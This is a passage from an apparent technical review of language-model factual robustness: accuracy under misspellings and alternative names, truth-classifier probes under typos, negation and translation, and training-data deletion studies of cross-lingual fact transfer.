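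In a preliminary test of Pythia-12B on PopQA, the net drop in score understated how many individual answers changed. Of 14,489 pairs of questions, the model answered 7,106 correctly under the usual name. Under the alternative name, it got 2,821 of these wrong but got 608 right that it had missed before. Its score therefore fell by 31%, although 40% of its right answers had become wrong. The pairs include all kinds of alternative names, not just misspellings.

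As with "Cathay" for China, a wrong answer about "Covaleski" may only mean that the model doesn't recognise the name. Word counts from the training text offer some evidence that facts are not tied to one spelling. When questions used an alternative name, accuracy was higher if the text mentioned the person or thing more often under any name, even after the researchers controlled for how often the alternative name itself appeared. The correlation is weak, at 0.15 for Pythia-12B, and could arise partly because the names resemble each other, as "Christian Ronaldo" still contains "Ronaldo".

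Common misspellings are also a fairly mild test, because they appear all over the web and models' training data will have included many of them. In Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, realistic slips on neighbouring keys lowered scores less than random letter changes. On exam questions in four languages with errors in 10% of the words, Gemma 3 4B scored 43.4% when the errors were realistic and 35.7% when they were random. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained similar slips. A typing error can therefore be absent from an adapter's training data but present in the underlying model's.

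### Typing errors in exam questions

The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) concludes from the few studies then available that all large language models do worse on misspelled text. Later results are less uniform. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) tested 12 open models on multiple-choice questions with typing errors in up to half the words. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini lost 10.6%, the largest drop. On the harder MMLU-Pro, two small Gemma models scored slightly better with errors than without.

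They found no clear trend on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and suggest that the difficulty of the questions outweighs the effect of the errors. A simpler explanation may be that models of this size often have to guess on GPQA, and a guess is no worse for a misspelled question. With four options, random guessing scores 25%, so a better measure of loss is

share lost above chance = (before − after) / (before − 25%)

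Correcting for chance can greatly increase the measured loss. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), replacing characters in Japanese exam questions lowered the average score of the models tested from 56.3% to 49.4%, a loss of 12% of the original score but 22% of the part above chance. The open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 88.3% to 79.7%, losing 14% of its score above chance. The scores appear to be out of 128 questions, in which case the model answered 11 fewer correctly. Errors typical of Japanese typing software barely lowered the average, to 55.7%.

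Whether larger models handle typing errors better also depends on the measure. Zhao and colleagues report that errors in 10% of words lowered the average score over several tasks by 9.9% for the smallest Gemma 3 model, 5.7% for the middle one and 3.7% for the largest. In points, the losses are about 2.4, 2.9 and 2.3, so the largest model loses almost as much as the smallest. The averages include translation and mathematics as well as exam questions.

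Typing errors still affect much stronger models, though the evidence comes from tasks that require little or no recall of facts. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on four tasks of 100 questions each, covering reading, common sense and mathematics. Neighbouring-key typos in 10% of the words lowered its average score from 90.8% to 81.5%. When the model reasoned before answering, the score fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Adding filler words such as "um" hardly affected the open models in the study, so longer prompts alone don't explain such losses. Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the damage to errors splitting familiar words into unusual tokens, which draw attention away from the rest of the prompt.

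In the reading task, the prompt includes a passage containing the needed information, but typing errors still lowered GPT-5.4's score from 88% to 77% without reasoning. A model can therefore fail on a mistyped question for reasons unrelated to what it has stored. To separate the errors' effect on recall from their effect on reading, researchers could ask the same mistyped factual question with and without a correctly spelled passage that states the answer. If the errors lowered accuracy more without the passage, the difference would indicate how much they interfere with recall.

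## Classifiers of true and false statements under typos, reordering and translation

A truth classifier predicts whether a statement is true from a model's internal activations rather than from its answers. Haller and colleagues trained such classifiers on ten models, using misspelled, reordered, negated or translated statements. The classifiers generally got worse at telling true from false as the statements looked stranger. The researchers conclude that models rely on a statement's superficial resemblance to their training text to determine whether it is true.

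The decline in scores is well supported for eight of the ten models, but the explanation for it is less certain. Typing errors make a sentence both unfamiliar and hard to read, and translation lowered the scores without making the sentences less familiar by the researchers' measure. The classifiers may also have detected which words go together rather than which statements are true.

### Reading truth from a model's activations

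Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built the True-False dataset of 6,084 statements on six topics. For most topics, they took true statements from a table ("Oranjestad is a city in Aruba") and made false ones by inserting a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They ran each statement through a model, recorded one layer's activations at the last token, and trained a small neural network to label the statement true or false. They tested the network on a topic left out of its training data. At the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy with Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B, where chance is 50%.

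They also compared the classifier's output with the probability that OPT assigns to the whole sentence. Misspelling a name, as in "Kevin Duarnt is a basketball player", made the sentence about 190 billion times less probable, while the classifier's score fell only from 0.99 to 0.71. For "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which uses a rare word for a basketball player, the score was 0.05. These are single examples, but they show that a classifier can still classify a true statement correctly when a name is misspelled, yet misclassify one that contains a rare word.

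Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a simpler classifier. If μ_true and μ_false are the average activations for true and false statements, the vector

θ = μ_true − μ_false

points from false to true, and a statement's score is how far its activations x lie in that direction, θ · x. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, classifiers trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Word association can't easily explain this, since the words in a true comparison go together no better than those in a false one. Shifting the activations of Llama 2 13B along one such direction also made the model label false statements "TRUE" almost as confidently as true ones, so the direction affects what the model outputs.

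Marks and Tegmark warn that a classifier can learn other features that correlate with truth in its training data. One is "close association", such as the link between Beijing and China. Naming the closely associated country makes a plain statement about a city's location true, but makes a negated one false. The probability that Llama 2 70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for plain statements about cities and at −0.63 for negated ones.

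P(True) uses the model's output instead of its activations. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. Haller and colleagues do the same with statements, after six solved examples, and compute

P(True) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two letters. This requires no training. Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger ones were almost always better at judging their own answers.

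Haller and colleagues score all these methods by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It has a simpler meaning:

AUC = share of pairs (true statement, false statement) in which the true one gets the higher score

Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.

### A classifier that fails to transfer

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30B and then added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". At one layer, classifiers trained on affirmative statements were 82% accurate on scientific facts but only 37% on the negated versions. Also training on the affirmative versions of the same facts and on 550 negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts to 57%. Levinstein and Herrmann infer that the classifiers had probably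 learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data. They list many candidates, including "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed".

Activations can contain information about truth even when a classifier's accuracy is 37%, because reversing every verdict would raise the accuracy to 63%. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports an extreme case. At layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a linear classifier trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUC near zero on their negations, which means it separated true from false almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. In the middle layers, the same kind of classifier worked on negated statements too.

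A classifier can therefore fail on altered statements for two reasons. Let A(x → y) be the AUC of a classifier trained on statements of type x and tested on type y. Then

A(clean → clean) − A(clean → altered) = [A(clean → clean) − A(altered → altered)] + [A(altered → altered) − A(clean → altered)]

The first bracket is the loss that remains when researchers train a new classifier on the altered statements. The second is the further loss when they use the old classifier instead. Levinstein and Herrmann's first test measures the sum of the two, in accuracy rather than AUC. Haller and colleagues both train and test on altered statements, so they measure only the first bracket, and they take a loss there as evidence about the model's representations.

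Two recent studies tested classifiers on reworded text without retraining them, so they can't show whether a retrained classifier would do better. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an "honesty direction" that worked almost perfectly on the original questions in five models, but its AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded ones. The paper takes this as evidence that the direction depends on phrasing, but a new classifier might have separated the reworded questions well. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.926 for classifiers trained on original answers and tested on reworded answers to new questions. However, the rewording was very mild and only added an opening such as "Simply put".

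A low score from a newly trained classifier shows only that this type of classifier, with this much training data, didn't find the information. Noisy statements are also harder to learn from, so a classifier trained on clean statements might do better on altered statements than one trained on the altered statements themselves. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which studies truth classifiers in deceptive contexts, recommends testing one fixed direction in every condition and reporting its results beside those of the newly trained classifiers. If the fixed direction still separated true from false statements when they were misspelled, that would show the information was still there.

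### How Haller and colleagues altered the statements

The ten models were four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, four OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion, and two Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion. Besides the True-False statements, Haller and colleagues used questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, which often requires some reasoning. They paired each question with one of its candidate answers to make a true or false statement. The table shows how each alteration could change one statement.

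| Alteration | How it works | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Oranjestad is a city in Aruba |
| Typing errors | Changes, adds or deletes one to five random characters | Oranjestd is a citu in Aruba |
| Punctuation noise | Inserts a symbol every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters | Oranj!estad; is a, city. in A?ruba |
| Negation | Adds "not" and swaps the true and false labels | Oranjestad is not a city in Aruba |
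| "Yoda" word order | Moves the end of the sentence to the front | A city in Aruba, Oranjestad is |
| Translation | Translates by machine into French or Spanish | Oranjestad est une ville d'Aruba |

Haller and colleagues trained over 2,000 classifiers, some linear and some with Azaria and Mitchell's non-linear design. Each learned from five-sixths of the statements and was tested on the rest. Unlike Azaria and Mitchell, they mixed the topics, so a classifier could learn from "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and then be tested on "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Mixing the topics makes it easier for a classifier to exploit patterns in the examples. Training the same classifiers on a network with random parameters, as Zhong and colleagues did with tuned prompts, would show how much those patterns contribute to their accuracy.

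For each model they tried several layers, picked the one that worked best on the original statements, and used it for the altered statements too. This favors the original statements, because another layer might have worked better on the altered ones. Poulis and colleagues found that the best layer varies with the task. True and false statements became separable in early layers for simple facts, but only in much later layers when the statements required counting or arithmetic. A model may also need more layers to process a misspelled sentence.

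### Perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity

Haller and colleagues needed a common scale for such different alterations. They used perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a sequence of N tokens u₁, ..., u_N,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(u_i | u₁, ..., u_i₋₁))

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. The reasoning is that a model trained to predict its training text should also predict similar text well.

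To check this, they counted how often each sequence of six tokens g_i in a statement appears in OLMo's public training text. With m sequences in the statement and c(g_i) occurrences of each, their measure of familiarity is

log((1/m) × Σ c(g_i))

Across 12 versions of the True-False set, this measure correlated with perplexity at −0.69, so more familiar versions tended to have lower perplexity, as expected. The correlation leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and with only 12 points, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.2 to −0.9. The result supports using perplexity as a rough guide to the familiarity of whole sets of statements, but it doesn't show that perplexity ranks individual sentences correctly.

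The researchers also repeated their main analysis with the counts in place of perplexity. OLMo 7B Instruct still did worse on less familiar versions. The appendix describes the decline as more pronounced by this measure, but it compares OLMo's slopes with those of Llama 3.1 8B. Compared with OLMo's own slopes with perplexity, the decline is about a third smaller.

### Results

On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. The AUC fell as perplexity rose. On the other datasets, the non-linear classifier's AUC started at 0.75 or higher and also fell.

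Haller and colleagues summarise each decline by the slope of a straight line fitted to AUC against perplexity, which they call a standardised slope. They take a more negative slope as a sign of a less robust model.

| Model | True-False, non-linear classifier | True-False, P(True) | MMLU, non-linear classifier | MMLU, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.12 | −0.47 | −0.13 |
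| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −0.92 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −1.45 | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.54 | −0.49 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.70 | −1.66 | −1.46 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 | −1.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

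For the Llama and OLMo models, the performance of both kinds of activation classifier declined on all four datasets. The evidence of a decline is much weaker for Gemma. None of the 4B model's slopes for the non-linear classifier differs from zero by more than about one standard error. This might mean Gemma is robust, but a classifier that never worked would also have a flat slope. Several of Gemma's slopes for the linear classifier are 0.00 with an error of 0.00, which suggests that the AUC hardly varied, perhaps because it stayed near chance.

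Haller and colleagues then kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in an ordinary multiple-choice test. The classifiers' AUC started higher on these questions but declined at a similar rate. The non-linear classifier's slope was −0.67, against −0.53 for all questions, and the slope for P(True) was −0.67, against −0.59. Some of the correct answers will have been guesses, but probably too few to explain a decline as steep as the one for all questions.

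The decline therefore isn't limited to facts the model lacks. However, the model answered these questions in their original form, so the result doesn't show whether distorting a statement damages the model's information about the fact or prevents the model from recognising what the statement is about.

### Slopes that are too steep

With a single predictor, a fully standardised slope can't be larger than 1 in size. If b is the ordinary slope, s_x the standard deviation of the perplexities and s_y that of the AUC scores, the standardised slope is

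β = b × s_x / s_y

which is the correlation between the two. About a fifth of the 120 slopes in the appendix exceed 1 in size, and the steepest is −5.30. Haller and colleagues must have scaled them in some other way.

One possibility is that they divided by standard deviations S_x and S_y computed over several models or datasets together. The reported slope would then be

β′ = r × (s_y / S_y) × (S_x / s_x)

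where r is the correlation within one model and dataset. Under this formula, a slope can be steep because the AUC fell a long way (large s_y) or because the perplexities barely varied (small s_x). Suppose the AUC of two models falls from 0.98 to 0.88, while perplexity rises by 40 for one and by 10 for the other. The second slope is four times as steep, although both models lost the same amount.

The MMLU results fit this explanation. For the non-linear classifier on Llama 3.1 8B, the slope is −1.76 in the main results but −0.53 in the comparison with correctly answered questions, for what looks like the same test. The main results use 11 topics, and the second comparison may use all 57. Differences in how robust the topics are probably don't explain the gap alone, since the average slope is −1.06 for the 11 topics and −0.79 for all 57. For P(True), the two slopes are −1.95 and −0.59. Both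 methods' slopes shrink by the same factor, 3.3, as they would if the spread or scaling of perplexity had changed but the loss of AUC had not.

This also casts doubt on the comparison of topics. High-school history has some of the steepest slopes, at about −1.8 to −2.0, but its questions are roughly ten times as long as those in most topics, so five typos change their perplexity very little. A modest loss of AUC could then produce a steep slope. Virology has a slope of only −0.05, but its AUC started at 0.59 and had little room to fall. The researchers name marketing among the robust topics, though its slope of −0.79 equals the average for all topics.

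Haller and colleagues report that models do not learn topics with lower perplexity more robustly, and suggest that more training text on a topic may do little for robustness. But perplexity is a doubtful measure of the amount of training text here, because long passages tend to have low perplexity whatever the topic, since the earlier words help to predict the later ones.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of robustness in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, measuring how far a truth classifier's boundary moves when the definition of truth changes. The same project's *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* reports more stability for familiar content. Familiarity with a subject may therefore matter even if perplexity across MMLU topics does not reveal it.

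### Did the largest model do worst?

Llama 3.1 70B was the least robust model on True-False when measured with the non-linear classifier, but it was more robust than the 3B and 8B models when measured with P(True). Haller and colleagues suggest that larger scale may make representations less robust, while P(True) improves slightly with scale.

The evidence for the first claim is thin. The 70B model's slope of −1.53 has a standard error of 0.34, so it is not clearly different from the slopes of the two OLMo 7B models (−1.45 and −1.37). Within the Llama family, the researchers leave out the 1B model because its AUC on the original statements was only 0.59 and could not fall far. That reason fits its P(True) slope of −0.12, but its slope with the non-linear classifier was −0.71, steeper than those of the 3B and 8B models. With the 1B model included, the slopes do not steepen steadily with size.

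A larger model might also assign lower perplexity to misspelled text, which would steepen its slope without a greater loss of AUC. But this can't explain why the two methods disagree, because they use the same perplexities. If their AUC scores are scaled alike, the 70B model's non-linear classifier lost about four times as much AUC as P(True) did. In the 8B model, the classifier lost less than P(True) did.

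The choice of layers may be part of the reason. Haller and colleagues tried layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. These cover the upper half of the 8B model's 32 layers well, but they skip more than 40 of the 70B model's 80 layers, all in the middle. In the 70B model, layers 16 to 28 are only 20 to 35% of the way through, about the same relative depth as the layers of the 8B model where Poulis and colleagues found that classifiers reverse on negated statements. The 70B model may represent the truth of misspelled statements best in untested layers. P(True) doesn't have this problem, because it uses the model's final output.

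The prompts also differ. The P(True) prompt includes six examples and asks the model to assess the statement, while the activation classifiers use the statement alone. Poulis and colleagues found that an instruction to assess correctness changes the direction that separates true from false, and can help classifiers work on other factual tasks. Training the activation classifiers on prompts that include the P(True) question would show whether the 70B model still does badly when it is asked to assess the statement.

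### Unfamiliar or unreadable

Typing errors raise perplexity and remove information at the same time. "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" has 29 characters including spaces, and 15 of them belong to the two names. If errors fall at random, the chance that k of them all miss the names is

(14/29)^k

This is 48% for one error and under 3% for five. One changed letter can turn Iran into Iraq, and one changed digit can turn an atomic number of 11 into 17. The statement may then be false while its label still says "true". If this happened to a share q of the true statements, and an otherwise perfect classifier ranked them at random against the false ones, its AUC would be

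1 − q/2

With one true statement in ten affected, the AUC would fall to 0.95 even if the model's knowledge were perfectly robust. Heavier distortion would lower the AUC further and raise perplexity, so the two would be correlated whether or not familiarity matters.

Punctuation noise doesn't delete any letters, so a reader can still recognize "Oranj!estad" as Oranjestad. But it breaks names into unusual tokens, which Zhu and colleagues identified as the main way typing errors harm models even when the answer is in the prompt. The model might then fail to connect the broken name with a fact it has stored. That would be a real weakness, but a different one from having learned only a surface association.

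Comparing errors in names with errors in ordinary words would help separate these explanations. If "Oranjestad is a ctiy in Aruba" lowered the AUC as much as "Ornajestad is a city in Aruba", damaged names could not be the main cause. Researchers could also ask the model to correct each sentence, then train and test classifiers only on the statements it restores exactly. If the AUC still fell, that would be better evidence that the model's information about truth depends on familiar wording.

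"Yoda" word order keeps every name intact, so the decline there is harder to attribute to lost information. But the reordering changes the direction of recall as well as the familiarity of the wording. A left-to-right model normally processes "Oranjestad" first and can retrieve Aruba before the end of the sentence. In "A city in Aruba, Oranjestad is", the answer comes before the subject, which resembles the reverse questions on which GPT-5 recalled fewer of its encoded facts.

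Translation is the clearest problem for the familiarity account. With Llama 3.1 8B, translating the statements lowered the AUC more than the other changes did but did not measurably raise perplexity. If unfamiliarity caused the decline, the classifiers should have separated true from false statements about as well in translation as in the original. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that representations can degrade even when the text remains familiar by their measure.

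Perplexity may be misleading here because it is an average per token, and models often split French and Spanish words into more pieces than English ones. The later pieces of a word are easy to predict, which lowers the average. Counts of six-token sequences in OLMo's training text can test this, because that text is overwhelmingly English. If translated statements have very low counts, they are unfamiliar to OLMo after all.

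The loss could also have causes other than familiarity. The model may have learned fewer facts from French and Spanish text, and the translation program may have changed the meaning of some statements. Researchers could estimate the damage from translation by translating the translated statements back into English and testing those versions. If they scored as well as the originals, the loss would have to come from the model's handling of French and Spanish.

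### Truth or association

Negating the statements changed neither their perplexity nor the AUC of the activation classifiers. Haller and colleagues conclude that the representations are robust to negation, and that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from their trained classifiers. The second conclusion seems right, but the first doesn't follow, because a model that had only learned word associations could produce the same result.

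Suppose the activations encode only that "Oranjestad" and "Aruba" are closely associated. A classifier trained on plain statements can learn to label closely associated pairs true, and one trained on negated statements can learn to label them false. Both would score well without finding a representation of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann's test, which their classifiers failed, could expose this reversal because it checks whether a classifier transfers from one kind of statement to another. Training a new classifier on each kind can't expose it.

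P(True) can't reverse its labels in this way, because the model has to judge the statement itself. The AUC of P(True) fell noticeably on negated statements, although their perplexity had not changed. Earlier tests showed that models have trouble with "not" even when they have stored the fact, so this drop doesn't show that the model lacks the facts.

Word association is especially useful for classifying statements in the True-False set, because most of its false statements contain a value from a randomly chosen row, which is usually less closely associated with the subject than the correct value. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* criticises synthetic datasets of this kind as unrealistic and creates more plausible false statements. The AUC of 0.96 on the original set could therefore owe a good deal to word association, and the fall under distortion could be partly a loss of that signal.

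Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that when a model gives a false answer because of a learned association, its internal processes resemble those of factual recall. If so, a truth classifier may accept a false statement because its words are strongly associated. For example, GPT-J named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, and its classifier might well accept that statement.

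Other evidence suggests that larger models represent more than association. Classifiers that Marks and Tegmark trained on statements about numbers also worked on statements about Spanish words. Poulis and colleagues found that in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a direction that works for both plain and negated statements becomes more important than one that reverses under negation. But neither result shows which of these signals Haller and colleagues' classifiers used, or which one typos weaken.

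A linear classifier trained on plain and negated statements together would be more informative. A strong word association suggests that a plain statement is true but that a negated one is false, so a linear classifier can't succeed by using association alone. A non-linear one could, by combining association with the presence of "not". Researchers could then distort both kinds of statement and train the classifier again. They could also choose false answers that appear with the subject more often than the right one does, such as Google for Bell Labs. If the AUC were high on the original statements and fell after distortion, the drop would be much harder to explain as a weakened word association.

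## Removing facts from the training text

If a model's training text doesn't include Dante's birthplace, the model can't have stored it, so a correct answer must be a guess or an inference. Researchers who control the training text can therefore measure how many correct answers come without a stored fact. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled the training text to study whether facts carry over between languages. They deleted 500 chosen facts from Persian text, trained an English model further on that text, and asked the model for those facts in Persian. If the deletion was complete, the model could have learned them only from English.

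After the most thorough deletion, the model picked the right answer out of five options 42.4% of the time when the wrong options were random, and 32.4% of the time when they were close to the right one. Random choice scores 20%, and a model that had never been trained on Persian scored 31.4% and 26.0%. So the model seems to have transferred only a little of its English knowledge to Persian, and the random wrong options made the transfer look larger. The amount is uncertain, mainly because the study has no model trained on Persian with the facts removed from both languages.

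### The facts and the deletions

The 500 facts form the SIFT dataset (Stratified Intervention Facts for Transfer), with 25 facts for each of 20 relations, such as capital, occupation and place of death. The subjects of 386 facts are known worldwide, like Albert Einstein, and those of the other 114 belong to Iran or the Persian-speaking world. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the facts, and a native Persian speaker checked them and replaced the bad ones. The researchers wanted subjects common enough in Persian text for their deletion to matter, but not so common that deleting them would distort the text. Deleting subjects such as Iran, China, Russia, Samsung and Microsoft would have removed about 6% of the text.

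The model has 572 million parameters and had already read 187 billion tokens of English. Oji and colleagues trained copies of it on 55 to 61 billion tokens of Persian web text, with some English mixed in to keep it from forgetting. One copy got the full Persian text. The others got these versions:

- **Subject and object together.** The researchers deleted each sentence that names both, such as "Einstein died in Princeton", and kept sentences that name only one.
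- **Every mention of the subject.** They deleted every sentence that names Einstein, whatever it is about.
- **Neutral replacement.** They swapped those same sentences for stock ones that name the subject but would be true of any subject of that type.
- **Control.** They deleted a similar amount of text at random, but kept every sentence that names any of the subjects or objects.

To answer a question, the model compares five complete statements, one for each option o. Its score for an option is the log-probability of the statement, adjusted for its length L and averaged over five wordings t:

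score(o) = (1/5) × Σ_t (1/L_t) × log p(statement t with option o)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer.

### Random and close distractors

Each question has two sets of four distractors, one random and one close to the correct answer. The random distractors are answers to other questions about the same relation. Claude wrote the close distractors, following rules that differ by relation, and the researchers checked that they were wrong. For example, the close distractors for an Iranian figure's birthplace are other major Iranian cities.

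Suppose a model knows nothing about a poet from Shiraz except that his name sounds Iranian. If the other options are Paris, Tokyo, Vienna and Princeton, the name is enough to pick Shiraz. If they are Tehran, Isfahan, Tabriz and Mashhad, the name fits all five cities equally well, and the model has a one in five chance of being right. Accuracy also differs between random and close distractors in English, where no text was removed. The model trained without any Persian mentions of the subjects scored 67.4% in English with random distractors and 51.6% with close ones.

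Some of this gap may reflect incomplete knowledge rather than shortcuts. A model that has learned that Dante came from Tuscany, but not from which town, can reject Tokyo but not Siena. Questions with close distractors give no credit for knowing the region. Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting invented Persian names into the same questions, because any preference for Iranian cities would have to come from the name.

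For some relations, the close distractors probably also make shallow cues favor wrong answers, though Oji and colleagues treat the close set as if it removed those cues. For a place of death, the rules suggest using the person's birthplace and cities where they lived late in life as distractors. If the set included a question about where Dante died, Florence would be an obvious distractor for Ravenna, and a model that had only linked "Dante" with "Florence" would do worse than chance. This may be part of the reason no model in the study scored clearly above the floor on places of death, even after reading the full Persian text.

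### What each deletion did

| Training text | Persian text lost | Random distractors | Close distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | | 31.4% | 26.0% |
| Persian only | none | 43.8% | 35.0% |
| English, then full Persian | none | 61.6% | 46.6% |
| Control deletion | 7.8% | 61.4% | 47.2% |
| Subject and object together deleted | 0.6% | 54.2% | 40.0% |
| Every mention of the subject deleted | 8.5% | 42.4% | 32.4% |
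| Mentions replaced by neutral sentences | 8.1% | 35.2% | 28.0% |

All scores are for questions in Persian. The control deletion changed the score on close distractors by three questions out of 500, so the loss of text alone can't explain why accuracy fell by 14 points when the researchers deleted the subjects. The control also gives some idea of how much the score varies between training runs, which helps because the study has only one model for each condition.

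Deleting only the sentences that name both subject and object left much of the signal in place. The model scored 40.0% on close distractors, against 32.4% after full deletion. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model pieces facts together from neighbouring sentences. For example, a text might name Einstein in one sentence and say in the next that "he" died in Princeton. As evidence, they cite the facts that the model got wrong in English, which it can hardly have carried over to Persian. It got 30.1% of these right in Persian after the lighter deletion, but only 24.4% after the full one.

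Full deletion also removes the Persian spelling of "Einstein", so the model has little chance to learn whom the name refers to, and without that it can't use what it knows about him from English. Some of the drop from 40.0% to 32.4% could therefore be lost transfer from English. The neutral replacement was meant to test whether seeing the name helps. It lowered accuracy further on ordinary statements but raised it on question-and-answer wordings (from 28.2% to 31.1% with close distractors), so the result depends on the wording of the test. The neutral sentences also don't identify Einstein, so a better version would keep Persian sentences that describe him as the physicist behind relativity and delete only those that bear on where he died.

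### The floor

Oji and colleagues define the effect they want to measure as a difference between two situations. X_e is 1 if the model has had access to the fact in English, X_p is 1 if it has had access to it in Persian, M is 1 if shallow cues are available, and Y is 1 if the answer is right:

effect = E[Y | do(X_e = 1, X_p = 0, M = 0)] − E[Y | do(X_e = 0, X_p = 0, M = 0)]

For the first term, the researchers use the score of the model with all mentions deleted, tested on close distractors, which is 32.4%. They expect the second term to equal chance in theory, which would make the effect 12.4 points. In practice, they use the English-only model's score of 26.0% as the second term, which makes the effect 6.4 points.

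Surprisingly, a model with no Persian training beats chance, perhaps because English web pages contain enough scraps of Persian to teach it a little, or because the scoring favours words that happen to be right more often. The formula requires a comparison with a model trained from scratch on the Persian text with all the subjects deleted. This model is unsuitable because it has read the facts in English, so X_e is 1, and it can barely read the questions. If the correct comparison model also scored around 32%, these totals would show no sign of transfer.

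A comparison within the model gives somewhat better evidence. With close distractors, it answered 39.9% of the facts it got right in English correctly in Persian, and 24.4% of those it got wrong in English. For the English-only model, these figures are 27.5% and 24.1%. The researchers argue that if some facts were just easier, both models should show the gap. But the English-only model can't read Persian, so it wouldn't do better on easy Persian questions. The Persian-only model has a gap of 6 points with close distractors and 14.5 with random ones, although it never trained on the English text.

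If we nevertheless treat the whole gap as transfer, and 24.4% as the success rate without it, the share t of facts that carried over is given by

t + (1 − t) × 0.244 = 0.399

which makes t about 21%. Roughly a fifth of the facts that the model got right in English would then be available in Persian.

### A result that reverses with the distractors

The choice of distractors matters most for the Persian-related facts. The table gives the share of the facts each model got right in English that it also got right in Persian.

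| Model and facts | Random distractors | Close distractors |
|---|---|---|
| All mentions deleted, general facts | 48.7% | 41.5% |
| All mentions deleted, Persian-related facts | 55.2% | 25.0% |
| English only, general facts | 31.8% | 27.4% |
| English only, Persian-related facts | 44.2% | 29.2% |

A name cue explains two patterns in the results. With random distractors, facts about Iranian subjects appear to carry over better than facts about world-famous ones, but the order reverses with close distractors. The English-only model also does much better on Persian-related facts with random distractors, an advantage that nearly disappears with close ones.

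The second half of the reversal rests on very few facts. With close distractors, the model got 24 of the 114 Persian-related facts (21.1%) right in English, and random choice would get about 23. It got six of those 24 (25.0%) right in Persian, and four more would have brought it level with the general facts. The 25.0% is therefore a poor measure of transfer, because the model may have known almost none of these facts. With random distractors, the published percentages imply that it got about 58 right in English, so it lost more than half of its correct answers when the other options were Iranian too.

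The model does poorly on Persian-related facts because their subjects are rare in the English training text. The typical Persian-related subject appears 284 times, compared with 196,000 times for a general one. Across all the facts, transfer was close to its minimum for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and reached 46–51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million.

### Other edited training texts

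Other studies have also found that models can still learn facts when researchers delete the sentences or documents that pair subject and object. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reran short stretches of training on edited text, starting from early checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 or 7 billion parameters. They tested facts that the original model first got right at the end of each stretch. When they replaced every document that mentions both subject and object, accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above that of always giving the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentions either one, which was 17–44% of the text, the model did no better than that baseline on these facts. Its answers about other facts barely changed in either case.

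Since Nadkarni and colleagues removed whole documents, neighbouring sentences can't explain the knowledge that survived. But the model had already been trained on the unedited text that came before the edited stretch, and may have partly learned the facts from that text.

*Under the Influence* avoids this by training small models from scratch. Its researchers deleted every sentence that pairs the subject and object of a fact the full model had learned. They also deleted sentences that mention only one of the two, unless that name was very common. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the text fell from 18.8% to 15.1% in one collection and from 20.5% to 17.3% in another. These net changes understate the losses, because the filtered models also got some facts right that the full models had missed. In the first collection, the full model had learned about 113 facts, and the filtered model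 lost 52 of them, or 46%. In the second, it lost about 40%.

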